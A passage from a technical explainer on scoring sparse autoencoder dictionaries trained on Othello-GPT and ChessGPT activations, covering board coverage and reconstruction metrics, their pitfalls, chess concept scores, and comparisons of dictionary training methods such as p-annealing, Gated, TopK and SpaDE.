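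where *N* is the number of test positions, *P*(**x**ₙ) is the whole rebuilt board at the *n*-th of them and **b**ₙ is the true one. If the true board has 24 pieces and the rebuilt board has 22, of which 21 are correct, the F1 for that position is 0.91. A position where no labelled latent fires scores zero.

A small example shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 800 positions. One latent fires in 200 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 196 of them. Its precision is 0.98, but its recall is only 0.245 (196 of 800), so its F1 is 0.39. If no other latent does better, the knight on f3 contributes 0.39 to coverage. Now suppose the dictionary has four such latents, which fire on separate positions. Each has a precision above 95%, so each is labeled "white knight on f3". Together they fire in 800 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 784 of them. The rebuilt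 fact therefore has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.98, although each latent alone has an F1 of only 0.39.

The four latents might differ in what else they require, such as a white pawn on e4 for one and on d4 for another. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents that reliably indicate a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. They attribute their dictionaries' higher scores on reconstruction than on coverage to latents of this kind.

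The rule for rebuilding the board is simple enough for a person to follow, but it has two drawbacks. First, one labelled latent is enough to place a piece, so the mistakes of different latents add up, and redundant latents can lower the score. For example, if ten latents all fire on the same 190 correct positions and each also fires on 10 wrong ones of its own, each latent has a precision of 95%, but the ten together have a precision of only 66% (190 of 290 positions). Second, the rule treats each property separately, so it can put two pieces on the same square.

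Some labels may also be assigned by chance. With 8,192 latents and 768 properties, there are about 6.3 million pairs to check at each threshold, and a latent that fires only a few times may happen to have high precision for some piece. Cao and colleagues, who later used the same scoring suite on Othello dictionaries, describe a minimum of ten positions for a label. The separate test games also guard against this problem, because a label assigned by chance will mostly predict wrong pieces on new boards and lower the score.

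As printed, both formulas put the choice of threshold inside the average. Coverage could therefore use a different threshold for each property, and reconstruction a different one for each position, which would require knowing the true board in advance. The accompanying descriptions suggest a single threshold for the whole average. Karvonen and colleagues say that they calculated coverage at each threshold and kept the best result, and Karvonen's post describes reconstruction in the same way. The best threshold was usually 0%, 10% or 20%. Using a single threshold involves a compromise. For example, raising it to 50% would add the bishop on g4 to latent 172's labels, but the latent would then be on in fewer positions.

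### The main results

The table gives the best score any dictionary achieved on each measure, so the coverage and reconstruction scores in a row can come from different dictionaries.

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
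| Linear probe, trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The trained models' dictionaries recover most of the board. In Othello, their reconstruction score is within 0.04 of the supervised probes' score. Coverage is far lower than reconstruction in both games, so most of the recovered information must be spread over latents that are reliable when they fire but miss many cases. A search for one accurate latent per square, such as Huben's, would have missed most of this information.

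Karvonen and colleagues took the remaining gap between the dictionaries and the probes as a sign that the dictionaries do not capture everything the model represents. That may be true, particularly in chess, where the gap is 0.13. But the rule for rebuilding the board also loses information. A latent with a precision of 94% receives no label, even if it could identify what is on a square when combined with another latent, and the rule ignores how strongly a latent fires once it is over the threshold. A probe can combine all 512 numbers of the residual stream. Karvonen and colleagues warn that other ways of recovering the board from latents may give qualitatively different results, so a better method could narrow the gap with the same latents.

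The first row of the table comes from dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained on models with the same architecture but random weights. These models have learned nothing about either game, although their activations still depend on the input moves. If their dictionaries had scored well, the results for the trained models would have been weak evidence that those models had learned to represent the board. The dictionaries scored poorly, and simple arithmetic can account for much of their score.

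In Othello, unless a player has to pass, the disc just placed belongs to the opponent of the player who moves next. A latent that detects only the last token, such as "d3", is therefore an almost perfectly precise detector of "their disc on d3". Such latents are likely in a random network, since Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents in a random language model. A dictionary with one for every square would place exactly one correct disc on each rebuilt board. Over a 60-move game, this would give a reconstruction score of 0.08 if every position counts equally, or 0.06 if all positions are pooled into one F1. The random-weight dictionary scored 0.08, which could come entirely from detecting the last move.

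For chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues read the dictionaries at a full stop, which is the same character at every move. In the random-weight model, information about the moves can therefore reach that position only through random attention heads. A supervised probe on this model still scored 0.26, compared with 0.01 for dictionary reconstruction. The untrained activations therefore contain some information about the board, but hardly any latents indicate a piece with 95% precision.

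### Pieces that have not moved

Both chess scores exclude pieces on their starting squares. Otherwise, a dictionary can score well using only the move number. At the full stop in "5.", each side has made four moves, and most of the 32 pieces are still where they began. A latent that fires only at the fifth move would predict several of them, such as White's rook on a1, with more than 95% precision, and would receive all of those labels. It would place many correct pieces on every board at that stage without using any information about the particular game.

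Karvonen and colleagues measured how much pieces on their starting squares inflate the score, using a dictionary trained on activations after the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. The dictionary's reconstruction score was 0.52 when they counted those pieces and 0.01 when they left them out. Nearly all of its original score therefore came from reflecting how far the game had progressed. Leaving out both those pieces and blank squares lowered the linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the probe could read the rest of the board almost as well.

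The exclusion makes the chess measure narrower than its name suggests, because the 0.85 describes only how well the best dictionary locates pieces that have moved. An unmoved rook affects which moves are legal, but the score excludes it. Early positions also have very few pieces to score. After one move by each side, the F1 for the board depends on only two pieces.

Othello needs no such adjustment. The game starts with only four discs on the board, and their owners can change throughout. The number of moves played determines how many discs are on the board, but not who owns them.

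### A possible ceiling on Othello coverage

Cao and colleagues raise a problem with the Othello coverage score. According to them, the scoring suite sets up three properties for each square, "mine", "blank" and "theirs", which makes 192. It then masks the blank ones, so that they contribute nothing, but still divides the sum by 192. Only 128 properties can contribute, and even a perfect dictionary would score

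$$\frac{128}{192}=0.667$$

If this divisor produced the published 0.52, the average over the 128 properties that count is 0.52 × 192/128, or 0.78. Board reconstruction does not use the divisor, so its score of 0.95 would not change.

The 2024 paper appears to contradict this account in two places. It defines the Othello list as 8 × 8 × 2 properties and divides by the list's length, 128. It also reports a coverage of 0.99 for the linear probe, which would be impossible under a ceiling of 0.667. The second point is weaker than it looks, because for each game the table has the same number for the probe in both columns, and the appendix lists only one F1 per property type for probes. Karvonen and colleagues probably calculated a single F1 for the probe and entered it twice, without applying the formula they used for dictionaries.

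Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the ceiling did apply. They used the suite to score a large collection of Othello dictionaries, including some that Karvonen and colleagues had released, and kept the divisor of 192 so that their scores would be comparable. Their coverage scores reached only about 0.5. If the 2024 scores had used a divisor of 128, the published coverage of the best released dictionary should have been well above 0.5, but it was 0.52.

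The random-weight baseline also suggests a divisor of 192 rather than 128. The average "mine" or "theirs" property holds in roughly a quarter of positions, so a latent that always fires would have an average F1 of about 0.4. Dividing by 192 instead of 128 lowers this to 0.27, the score in the table. The match could be a coincidence, since a random-weight dictionary need not contain a latent that is nearly always on. But if the divisor were 128, a score of 0.27 would mean that the dictionary's best latents did worse than one that always fires and so carries no information.

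The evidence therefore favours 0.78, although the text of the 2024 paper doesn't settle which divisor it used. Without the correction, the scores are 0.52 for Othello and 0.48 for chess, so the two games' dictionaries seem equally far from having one latent per fact. With it, Othello dictionaries would be considerably closer than chess dictionaries to describing the board square by square. The chess list also has some dead entries, but they matter less. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, which rules out 32 of the 768 properties, and leaving out starting squares removes another 32. Even if the chess score counts all of these as zeros and includes 64 blank properties in its divisor, the corrected coverage is only 0.57.

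An average of 0.78 would be consistent with Huben's low counts. A latent that never fires wrongly and fires on 64% of the true cases has an F1 of 0.78. The formula for such latents gives it an AUROC of 0.82, below Huben's cut-off of 0.9. A dictionary could therefore have a latent of this quality for every disc on every square and still score zero out of 128 on his test.

Cao and colleagues also found that the file of Othello games they took from the same project is incomplete. The file is in alphabetical order and stops at a size limit of 45 megabytes, which cuts off many of the games that begin with e6. Those games make up 10.78% of the file instead of the 25% expected from the board's symmetry. The games are otherwise random and legal, but the imbalance can skew results for individual squares in ways that do not come from the model. This should matter little for an average over the whole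 board, but more for any claim that a dictionary represents one side of the board better than another.

### Two sets of chess scores

The 2024 paper gives two different sets of scores for chess. Its main table lists 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.48 for coverage. An appendix table, which also covers concepts such as checks and pins, lists 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage on the same 768 piece placements. Both tables are described as reporting the best dictionaries after layer 6.

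A change in scoring probably doesn't explain the difference between the two tables. Both give the probe a score of 0.98 and the random-weight dictionary scores of 0.01 and 0.11. If only one table had counted pieces on their starting squares, the random-weight scores would have differed greatly. A different divisor could lower coverage but would not change reconstruction. The tables differ only in the results for dictionaries from the trained model, so the appendix may come from an earlier or smaller batch of those dictionaries.

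Karvonen and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024 and at the NeurIPS conference later that year. This history does not resolve the question, because the revised text contains both sets of scores. Karvonen's *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives 0.85 for chess but takes its scores for a pinned piece and for an available *en passant* capture, a special pawn move, from the appendix. If the appendix dictionaries were weaker, these concept scores may also be lower than the best dictionaries could achieve.

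The chess dictionaries fall 0.13 short of the probes if their score is taken as 0.85, and 0.31 short if it is taken as 0.67. The published Othello reconstruction score of 0.95 has some outside support. Cao and colleagues scored eight Othello dictionaries of similar sparsity, five of them released by Karvonen and colleagues, and the best scored 0.938. Cao and colleagues did not score any chess dictionaries.

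## Chess concepts beyond single squares: checks, pins and forks

A list of pieces and squares leaves out much of what a chess player sees in a position, such as whether the king is under attack. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also scored their ChessGPT dictionaries on 140 properties beyond the positions of individual pieces. They chose these properties based on their own knowledge of chess and earlier research on AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They left out Othello because Othello-GPT's random training games involve no strategy.

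### How a program labels the concepts

Karvonen's earlier probe code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, relies on the python-chess library for labels of this kind. The library's reference page, *Core*, lists functions for most of the concepts.

A king is in *check* when an enemy piece attacks it, and the king's player must end the attack on the next move. The library has a function that tests for check. A program can determine whether a player *can give check* by testing whether any of the player's legal moves would put the enemy king in check.

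A *pin* holds a piece in place because the piece shields its own king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen. For example, a black bishop on b4 pins a white knight on c3 when the white king is on e1 and d2 is empty. Like the library, the study counts only pins to the king, and the earlier probe code counts only White's pinned pieces. Players use the word more broadly. Latent 172, described earlier, fires strongly when a white knight is on f3 and a black bishop is on g4. If White's queen is on d1 and e2 is empty, most players would call that knight pinned, but the study would not label it as pinned.

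In a *fork*, one piece attacks two or more enemy pieces at once. The study's definition covers forks of the opponent's major pieces, a term that normally means rooks and queens. The library has no function for forks, so the researchers had to write their own rule for the label.

*En passant* is a pawn capture allowed just after an enemy pawn advances two squares from its starting position and lands beside one's own pawn. On the next move only, that pawn can capture the enemy pawn as if it had advanced one square. *Castling* moves the king and a rook together. A player keeps the right to castle with a given rook only while neither the king nor that rook has moved. Castling rights therefore depend on the history of the game. If the king moves and then returns to its starting square, the player has lost them, even though the board looks the same.

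*Threatened squares*, which the opponent attacks, and *legal moves*, the squares to which the player can legally move a piece, each have a separate yes-or-no label for each of the 64 squares. The label for *ambiguous moves* is true when two pieces of the same type can reach the same square, so the notation needs an extra character, as in "Nbd2" when the knight on the b-file moves to d2.

### Scores in the trained and random models

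The table gives scores for the main concepts after layer 6. For a yes-or-no concept, board reconstruction predicts "yes" when at least one latent with 95% precision for the concept fires.

| Concept | Probe, trained | Reconstruction, trained | Coverage, trained | Probe, random | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
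| En passant available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Legal moves | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
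| Ambiguous moves | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Castling rights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Coverage is higher than reconstruction for forks, pins, ambiguous moves and available checks, although reconstruction is much higher for single squares. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this reversal to reconstruction's precision requirement. Few latents are 95% precise for "a check is available", so reconstruction can use very few of them, whereas coverage uses the latent with the best F1 even if it is often wrong.

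As with single squares, a latent that always fires can also earn some coverage. For a concept that holds in a share *p* of positions, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If a check were available in 35% of positions, a latent that is always active would score 0.52, which is the coverage of the random-weight dictionaries for this concept. The trained model's dictionaries reach only 0.54, which is almost no evidence that any latent detects available checks. The 0.57 for ambiguous moves is only slightly stronger evidence. The formula also explains how the random model can score 0.00 with a probe and 0.25 with a latent on pins. A probe has an F1 of zero if it always predicts "no", and an always-active latent would score 0.25 if White had a pinned piece in 14% of positions.

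Some concepts score well even in the random model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to correlations with the move number or with patterns in the text, such as the characters that record castling. Early in a game, nearly every player still has a queen and may still castle, so the move number helps predict both, as it did with unmoved pieces. Training raises reconstruction for "has a queen" only from 0.95 to 0.97. The rise for castling rights is larger, from 0.75 to 0.98, but a model could achieve much of it by detecting that the player has already castled or moved the king, which the text records directly.

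The same caution applies to the scores for threatened squares. In the starting position, Black attacks 22 of the 64 squares, counting those that hold its own pieces, and all 22 are on Black's side of the board. Many of them stay under attack for much of the game. A dictionary can therefore predict many of the threatened squares without following the particular game, which is consistent with the random model's score of 0.73. This does not explain the trained model's substantially higher score of 0.93.

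En passant gives the clearest evidence of board tracking. All three scores are at least 0.90 in the trained model and close to zero in the random one. The notation does not show when the capture is available. If Black has just played "d5", White can capture *en passant* only if that pawn came from d7 and a white pawn stands on c5 or e5. To detect this, the network has to combine the last move with the earlier history of at least two pawns. It does not need the whole board, or anything close to it, but the move number or the last move alone is not enough.

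Results for the chance to capture a queen are similar but less complete. Reconstruction scores 0.62, close to the probe's 0.66, and both score zero in the random model. Reconstruction uses only precise latents, so the dictionary contains latents that reliably indicate an attack on the queen, though together they miss many cases.

### The plus sign behind the perfect score for check

The notation marks every check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", so a latent can detect check a few characters later without representing where the pieces stand. The random model's score of zero does not rule this out, because that model has not learned to detect the plus sign either.

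In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 latents, from a dictionary of 4,096, that earlier scoring had identified as perfect classifiers of check. When they deleted the plus sign that marks check and left the move unchanged, these latents almost never fired, and the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%. They warn that the work was a five-day project and may contain bugs.

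The perfect score therefore depends heavily on a text marker, but the experiment does not rule out that ChessGPT can recognize a check from the board. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut the text just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time, so it can usually detect that a move gives check before the sign appears. They also expected the legal-move rate to fall below 60% if the model had lost all information about the check. In normal game records, a missing plus sign always means there is no check, so the edited text gives the model conflicting signals. The latents seem to follow the text, while some other part of the activations retains information about the threat.

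Several of the latents also encode details that the plus sign does not. Latent 614 seems to indicate that a rook or queen is attacking the king from above, and latent 3168 that one is attacking from the side. Another responds to attacks by a knight. The piece letter in "Nd4+" could reveal the knight, but the direction of a rook's attack depends on where the rook and the king stand. The latents appear to combine the plus sign with information about the board. Almost all of them have exceptions, and latent 2381 largely duplicates 614.

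To see whether the model uses these latents, Kutasov and Steinberg set all 30 to 30% of their maximum activation and decoded the result back into the residual stream. This greatly increased the score for "K", the character that begins a king move, even in positions with no check. It also raised the scores of characters that cannot occur at that point in a game record. About half the dictionary's latents fire strongly mostly at one kind of place in the text, such as after a full stop or after the "x" of a capture. Some of the 30 probably fire strongly mostly at places other than after a full stop, so activating all of them together creates a state the model would never normally reach.

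### Individual latents

The tables show how well some latent matches a concept that the researchers listed in advance, but inspecting individual latents can also reveal unlisted concepts. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate a latent that fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. This is more abstract than any piece placement because the latent has to respond to many different pairs of squares. Their slides include a rook threat as an example property, but the published list of concepts does not. The nearest scored concept is the ability to capture a queen. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) shows a similar rook-threat latent, described there as cherry-picked, in a network that receives the board as input.

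Another latent fires when a player blocks a diagonal check, which pins the blocking piece. It fires regardless of which piece blocks the check or where. These cases are a small subset of all pins, so the latent can be precise and still miss most pins. It could also detect many of these cases from the last two moves in the text, because when a bishop move gives check, a reply that neither moves the king nor captures anything must be a block. The latent's precision alone therefore does not show that it represents the lines between the pieces.

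In the example game, the *en passant* latent fires on only two characters, both times when the capture was available. One comes just after White moves a pawn from c2 to c4, beside Black's pawn on b4. Black is then about to move, but the scores in the table come only from positions where White is about to move. The example therefore supports the interpretation "the player to move can capture *en passant*", but it does not show the latent firing in the positions that produced the 0.90 score.

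Karvonen and colleagues read the latent for a knight on e2 or e7 as one fact seen from either side. A stricter test of this reading could use the python-chess function that flips the board vertically and swaps the colours, which turns "White's knight on e2" into "Black's knight on e7" and vice versa. If the reading is right, applying the function whenever Black is to move should let a single label fit the latent equally well on both players' turns. They did not report such a test.

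Karvonen and colleagues say that the rook-threat and pin latents, like the others in their main illustration, have a precision above 95%, but they don't report recall. They matched the *en passant* and knight latents to concepts "subjectively", based on the game records that activated them most. The strongest examples can make a latent seem to match a concept more closely than it does, as with latent 172 and the bishop on g4.

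### Low scores on forks, pins and available checks

A low dictionary score is hardest to interpret when the probe also scores poorly. The probe's F1 is between 0.66 and 0.72 for forks, pins, ambiguous moves and the chance to capture a queen. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that ChessGPT does not represent such concepts linearly, but leave open whether it represents them at all.

The network probably holds some information about pins, because the probe scores 0.67 on the trained model and zero on the random one. The probe may recognize only a few common arrangements, such as a bishop on b4 pinning a knight on c3. Detecting pins in general requires combining the positions of the attacker, the shielding piece and the king, and checking that the squares between them are empty. A linear probe cannot work out all these combinations by itself. A nonlinear probe might, but its success would not show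 whether the network computes pins, because piece positions are easy to read from the activations and a powerful enough probe could calculate the pin from them.

Measuring at the full stop could also affect the results, because ChessGPT only has to predict the first character of the move at that point. The fact that two knights can reach d2 becomes relevant only after it has written "N". The model may therefore resolve ambiguous moves, and perhaps compute some consequences of pins, at later characters that the study did not score.

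The probe for available checks reaches an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.19 for the random model's probe, so the trained network holds the information in a linear form. Dictionary reconstruction, however, recovers just 0.27. Many latents may each carry a little of the evidence, such as an open line towards the enemy king, but fall short of the 95% precision that the reconstruction rule requires. Alternatively, the evidence may lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A probe trained on the latents instead of the original activations could separate the two explanations, since a high score would mean that the dictionary had kept the information but divided it among its latents.

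## Ranking dictionary training methods by board recovery

Karvonen and colleagues devised their board scores partly to compare methods of training dictionaries. Researchers otherwise judge these methods mainly by how accurately the resulting dictionaries reconstruct activations at a given sparsity.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The L1 penalty stands in for the number of active latents, and this substitution has a side effect. Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and suppose that an activation of *a* would reconstruct the input best. With a squared error, training minimizes

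$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

and the minimum lies at *f* = *a* − λ/2. The activation is therefore λ/2 too low whenever the latent is active, and if *a* is below λ/2 the latent stays at zero. Researchers call this effect shrinkage. The 2024 baseline uses the distance instead of its square, which changes the size of the shortfall but not its direction.

To measure shrinkage, Karvonen and colleagues calculated the number γ by which one should divide all of a dictionary's reconstructions to make them fit best:

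$$\gamma=\arg\min_{\gamma'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}/\gamma'-\mathbf{x}\big\|_2^2$$

A value of 1 means no bias, and 0.8 means the reconstructions are about 20% too small. The paper reports values of around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, and suggests that the difference may come from the models or their data.

Shrinkage does not necessarily lower a board score. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds a fraction of its own maximum, so scaling all its activations down by the same factor would not change the score. Subtracting a fixed amount does more harm because it removes the weakest activations, some of which may be correct detections. A smaller λ would restore them but would also let more latents fire, a trade-off the newer designs try to avoid.

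### Gated autoencoders

In a standard autoencoder, one weighted sum determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The Gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate sum for each purpose:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x})=W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x})>0]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

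The first line computes the gate. In the second, the indicator is 1 for latents with an open gate and 0 for the rest, and the ReLU term supplies the strength. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}})\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi})\|_1+\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|_2^2$$

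The L1 penalty applies only to the gate values, so the strengths can take whatever size reconstructs the input best. The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 and passes no gradient back to the gate, so the penalty alone would close the gates. The third term prevents this by also training the gate values to reconstruct the input. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values do not influence the dictionary's directions.

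This design has three large weight matrices instead of the standard design's two. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that it needs 50% more computation per forward pass.

### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues proposed p-annealing as a cheaper remedy. It leaves the autoencoder unchanged and replaces the L1 penalty at training step *s* with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}(\mathbf{x},s)=\lambda_s\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p_s}$$

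With *p* = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As *p* approaches 0, each positive activation adds close to 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. At *p* = 0.2, an activation of 4 adds 1.32 and an activation of 0.01 adds 0.40. Turning off a weak latent therefore reduces the penalty much more than slightly weakening a strong one. The penalty still encourages sparsity but hardly shrinks the latents that remain active.

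Training with a low *p* from the start works badly because the penalty is no longer convex, and training can settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. The team saw this in early experiments, so they kept *p* at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training, at about step 36,600 (300 million tokens in batches of 8,192). The idea comes from compressive sensing, which recovers signals from few measurements.

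Changing *p* also changes the overall size of the penalty. Ten activations of 0.1 cost 1.0 in total at *p* = 1 but 6.3 at *p* = 0.2. A constant λ would therefore be too weak early in training or too strong at the end. The team found that a constant λ made annealing worse than using a fixed *p* throughout. They corrected for this by updating λ after each step:

$$\lambda_{s+1}=\lambda_s\,\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)^{p_s}}{\sum_{j}\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)^{p_{s+1}}}$$

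Here *j* runs over a queue of recent batches. The ratio compares the penalty on those batches' activations under the old and new values of *p*, and multiplying by it keeps the total penalty nearly constant between steps. Because the method changes only the penalty, it also works with a Gated autoencoder, where it replaces the L1 term on the gate values.

### TopK, BatchTopK and SpaDE

TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations on each input, as in the plain top-*k* runs that Quaisley tried. The remaining activations are no longer shrunk by a penalty, and the researcher sets L0 directly. Zhang objected that this makes simple positions use as many latents as complicated ones. BatchTopK addresses the objection by applying the limit to a whole batch. With *k* = 220 and 8,192 positions in a batch, it keeps the 1.8 million largest activations in the batch, so one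 position might use 150 latents and another 300.

SpaDE, a 2025 design by Hindupur and colleagues, replaces weighted sums with distances. Each latent has a prototype, a point **a**ᵢ in the same 512-dimensional space as the activations, and its score depends on how far the input lies from that point:

$$s_i(\mathbf{x})=-\lambda\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a}_i\|_2^2,\qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{sparsemax}(\mathbf{s}(\mathbf{x}))$$

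Sparsemax subtracts a common cut-off from all the scores and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the cut-off so that the remaining activations sum to 1. Only latents with relatively near prototypes stay active. Here λ controls how sharply the scores fall with distance, and a separate term in the training loss, γ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**x** − **a**ᵢ‖², discourages the use of distant prototypes. (This γ is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the measure of shrinkage.)

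A standard latent fires for every input on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of what other latents do. SpaDE latents instead fire in a region around a point, and the size of that region depends on neighbouring latents. Linear probes can recover the state of single squares from Othello-GPT, so flat boundaries already separate those states well. SpaDE might be better suited to clusters of similar positions.

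### The 2024 comparison

Karvonen and colleagues trained standard and Gated autoencoders, each with and without p-annealing, on both games. Annealing consistently improved the standard autoencoder's coverage and its trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. It also reduced shrinkage about as much as the Gated design did.

The comparison between p-annealing and Gated autoencoders is less clear. The paper describes the coverage of annealed standard autoencoders as comparable to that of Gated ones in one passage, but says in another that p-annealing shows clear improvements on the board scores, though the two look alike on L0 and loss recovered. In chess, some Gated dictionaries had higher loss recovered than annealed ones with similar coverage. The evidence is a set of scatter plots of individual dictionaries, without averages for each method or a measure of how much scores vary when training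 is repeated. It supports the claim that p-annealing roughly matched the Gated design without the extra computation, but not a firm ranking of the two.

The effect of dictionary size was easier to see. The board scores distinguished dictionaries of 4,096 latents from those of 8,192, which L0 and loss recovered could not do. In plots of either board score against L0, the standard autoencoders formed two parallel lines, with the larger dictionaries on the higher one.

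Part of this gain could come from the scoring method. Coverage uses the best latent for each fact, and doubling the number of candidates tends to improve the best one even if the average latent is no better. A larger dictionary can also split a latent into more specific ones, which raises precision and so helps board reconstruction. But splitting also lowers recall, which would tend to reduce coverage, so it cannot by itself explain why both scores rose. The larger dictionaries probably contained better detectors, and this improvement did not show up in the two standard measures.

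The best board scores came from dictionaries at the bend of the curve between L0 and loss recovered, where more active latents bring little further improvement in reconstruction. Researchers already preferred such dictionaries when they inspected latents by eye. The board scores therefore indicate the same range of sparsity as the standard measures, and are mainly useful for comparing dictionaries within that range.

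### Eight designs at similar sparsity

Cao and colleagues compared a wider set of designs on Othello-GPT, using dictionaries of 8,192 latents trained on activations after layer 6. They included the four designs from 2024 plus TopK, BatchTopK, SpaDE and their own variant, Cosine SpaDE, which scores prototypes by angle instead of distance.

With each design's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so a comparison at those settings would largely have measured sparsity. At an L0 of 32.5, the average latent is active on 0.4% of positions. A typical fact such as "my disc on d3" holds in about a quarter of positions, so a latent with that average activity could be active in at most 1.6% of the positions where the fact holds. At an L0 of 1,808, the average latent is active on 22% of positions and could cover up to 88% of them. Individual latents vary widely around these averages, but sparsity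 alone clearly affects which scores are possible.

To remove this effect, Cao and colleagues first found the best configuration of each design by averaging four rescaled measures: coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and the share of variance explained. These eight configurations had a mean L0 of 219. For each design, they then chose the dictionary whose L0 was closest to 219, regardless of its score. The chosen dictionaries had L0 values between 184 and 260.

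Dictionaries that use about the same number of latents can differ widely in how much of the board a person can read from them, with board reconstruction F1 ranging from 0.464 to 0.938. Cao and colleagues give numbers only for the two ends of this range. Their aim was to prepare a fair test of illegal-move detection, not to rank the designs by board recovery.

The range across the eight dictionaries is also hard to attribute to design alone, because their training differed too. Five of them (standard, p-annealed, Gated, Gated with p-annealing, and TopK) came from the collection that Karvonen and colleagues had released, and were trained on raw activations. Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardized activations, subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the average squared length was 512. They gave each dictionary the kind of input it had trained on. Rescaling does not affect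 the board score directly, because the threshold for each latent is relative to its maximum. It does affect training, since a penalty or learning rate that suits one scale may not suit another.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found much smaller differences. They computed both board scores for five autoencoder designs: standard, p-annealed, Gated, TopK and their own Matryoshka design. The best scores were fairly similar across designs and tended to occur at an L0 of 150 or below. They suggest that a higher L0 is a large fraction of what a residual stream with only 512 dimensions can represent.

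Both results can be right. Cao and colleagues included four designs that Bussmann and colleagues did not (Gated with p-annealing, BatchTopK, SpaDE and Cosine SpaDE), and any of these could account for the low end of the range. Their target L0 of 219 is also above the range where board scores tended to peak, partly because two of the four measures used to set it reward accurate reconstruction, which usually improves with more active latents. Scores may fall more for some designs than for others when L0 is above their best value. Comparing designs at a single L0 avoids one kind of unfairness, but it cannot show which design would do best at its own best sparsity.

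### Detecting illegal moves from changes between positions

Both board scores treat each position separately. To test whether dictionaries also help track a game from move to move, Cao and colleagues used them to detect illegal moves without labelled examples.

Their detector measures how far the model's internal state travels with each move. Let **z**ₜ be the residual stream after move *t*. The step length is

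$$d_t=\|\mathbf{z}_t-\mathbf{z}_{t-1}\|_2$$

Typical step lengths change over the course of a game, so the detector compares each one with the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same move number in legal games:

$$g_t=-\frac{d_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The minus sign gives unusually short steps a high score. The final score compares the average of *g* over the four steps starting at move *t* with its average over the four steps before:

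$$S_t=\sqrt{2}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{after}}-\bar g_{\text{before}}\big)$$

The square root puts the score on a standard scale. If the *g* values were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a variance of 1/2, and the factor would raise it to 1. The detector needs a set of legal games for comparison but no examples of illegal moves. It also needs three further moves before it can judge the current one.

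For the test, Cao and colleagues made two versions of each of 500 legal games by replacing one move between moves 10 and 34 and keeping all later moves unchanged. The replacement was an illegal move in one version and a different legal move in the other. The later moves no longer fit the board in either version, so this mismatch cannot by itself identify the illegal version, although an illegal move might make the mismatch worse.

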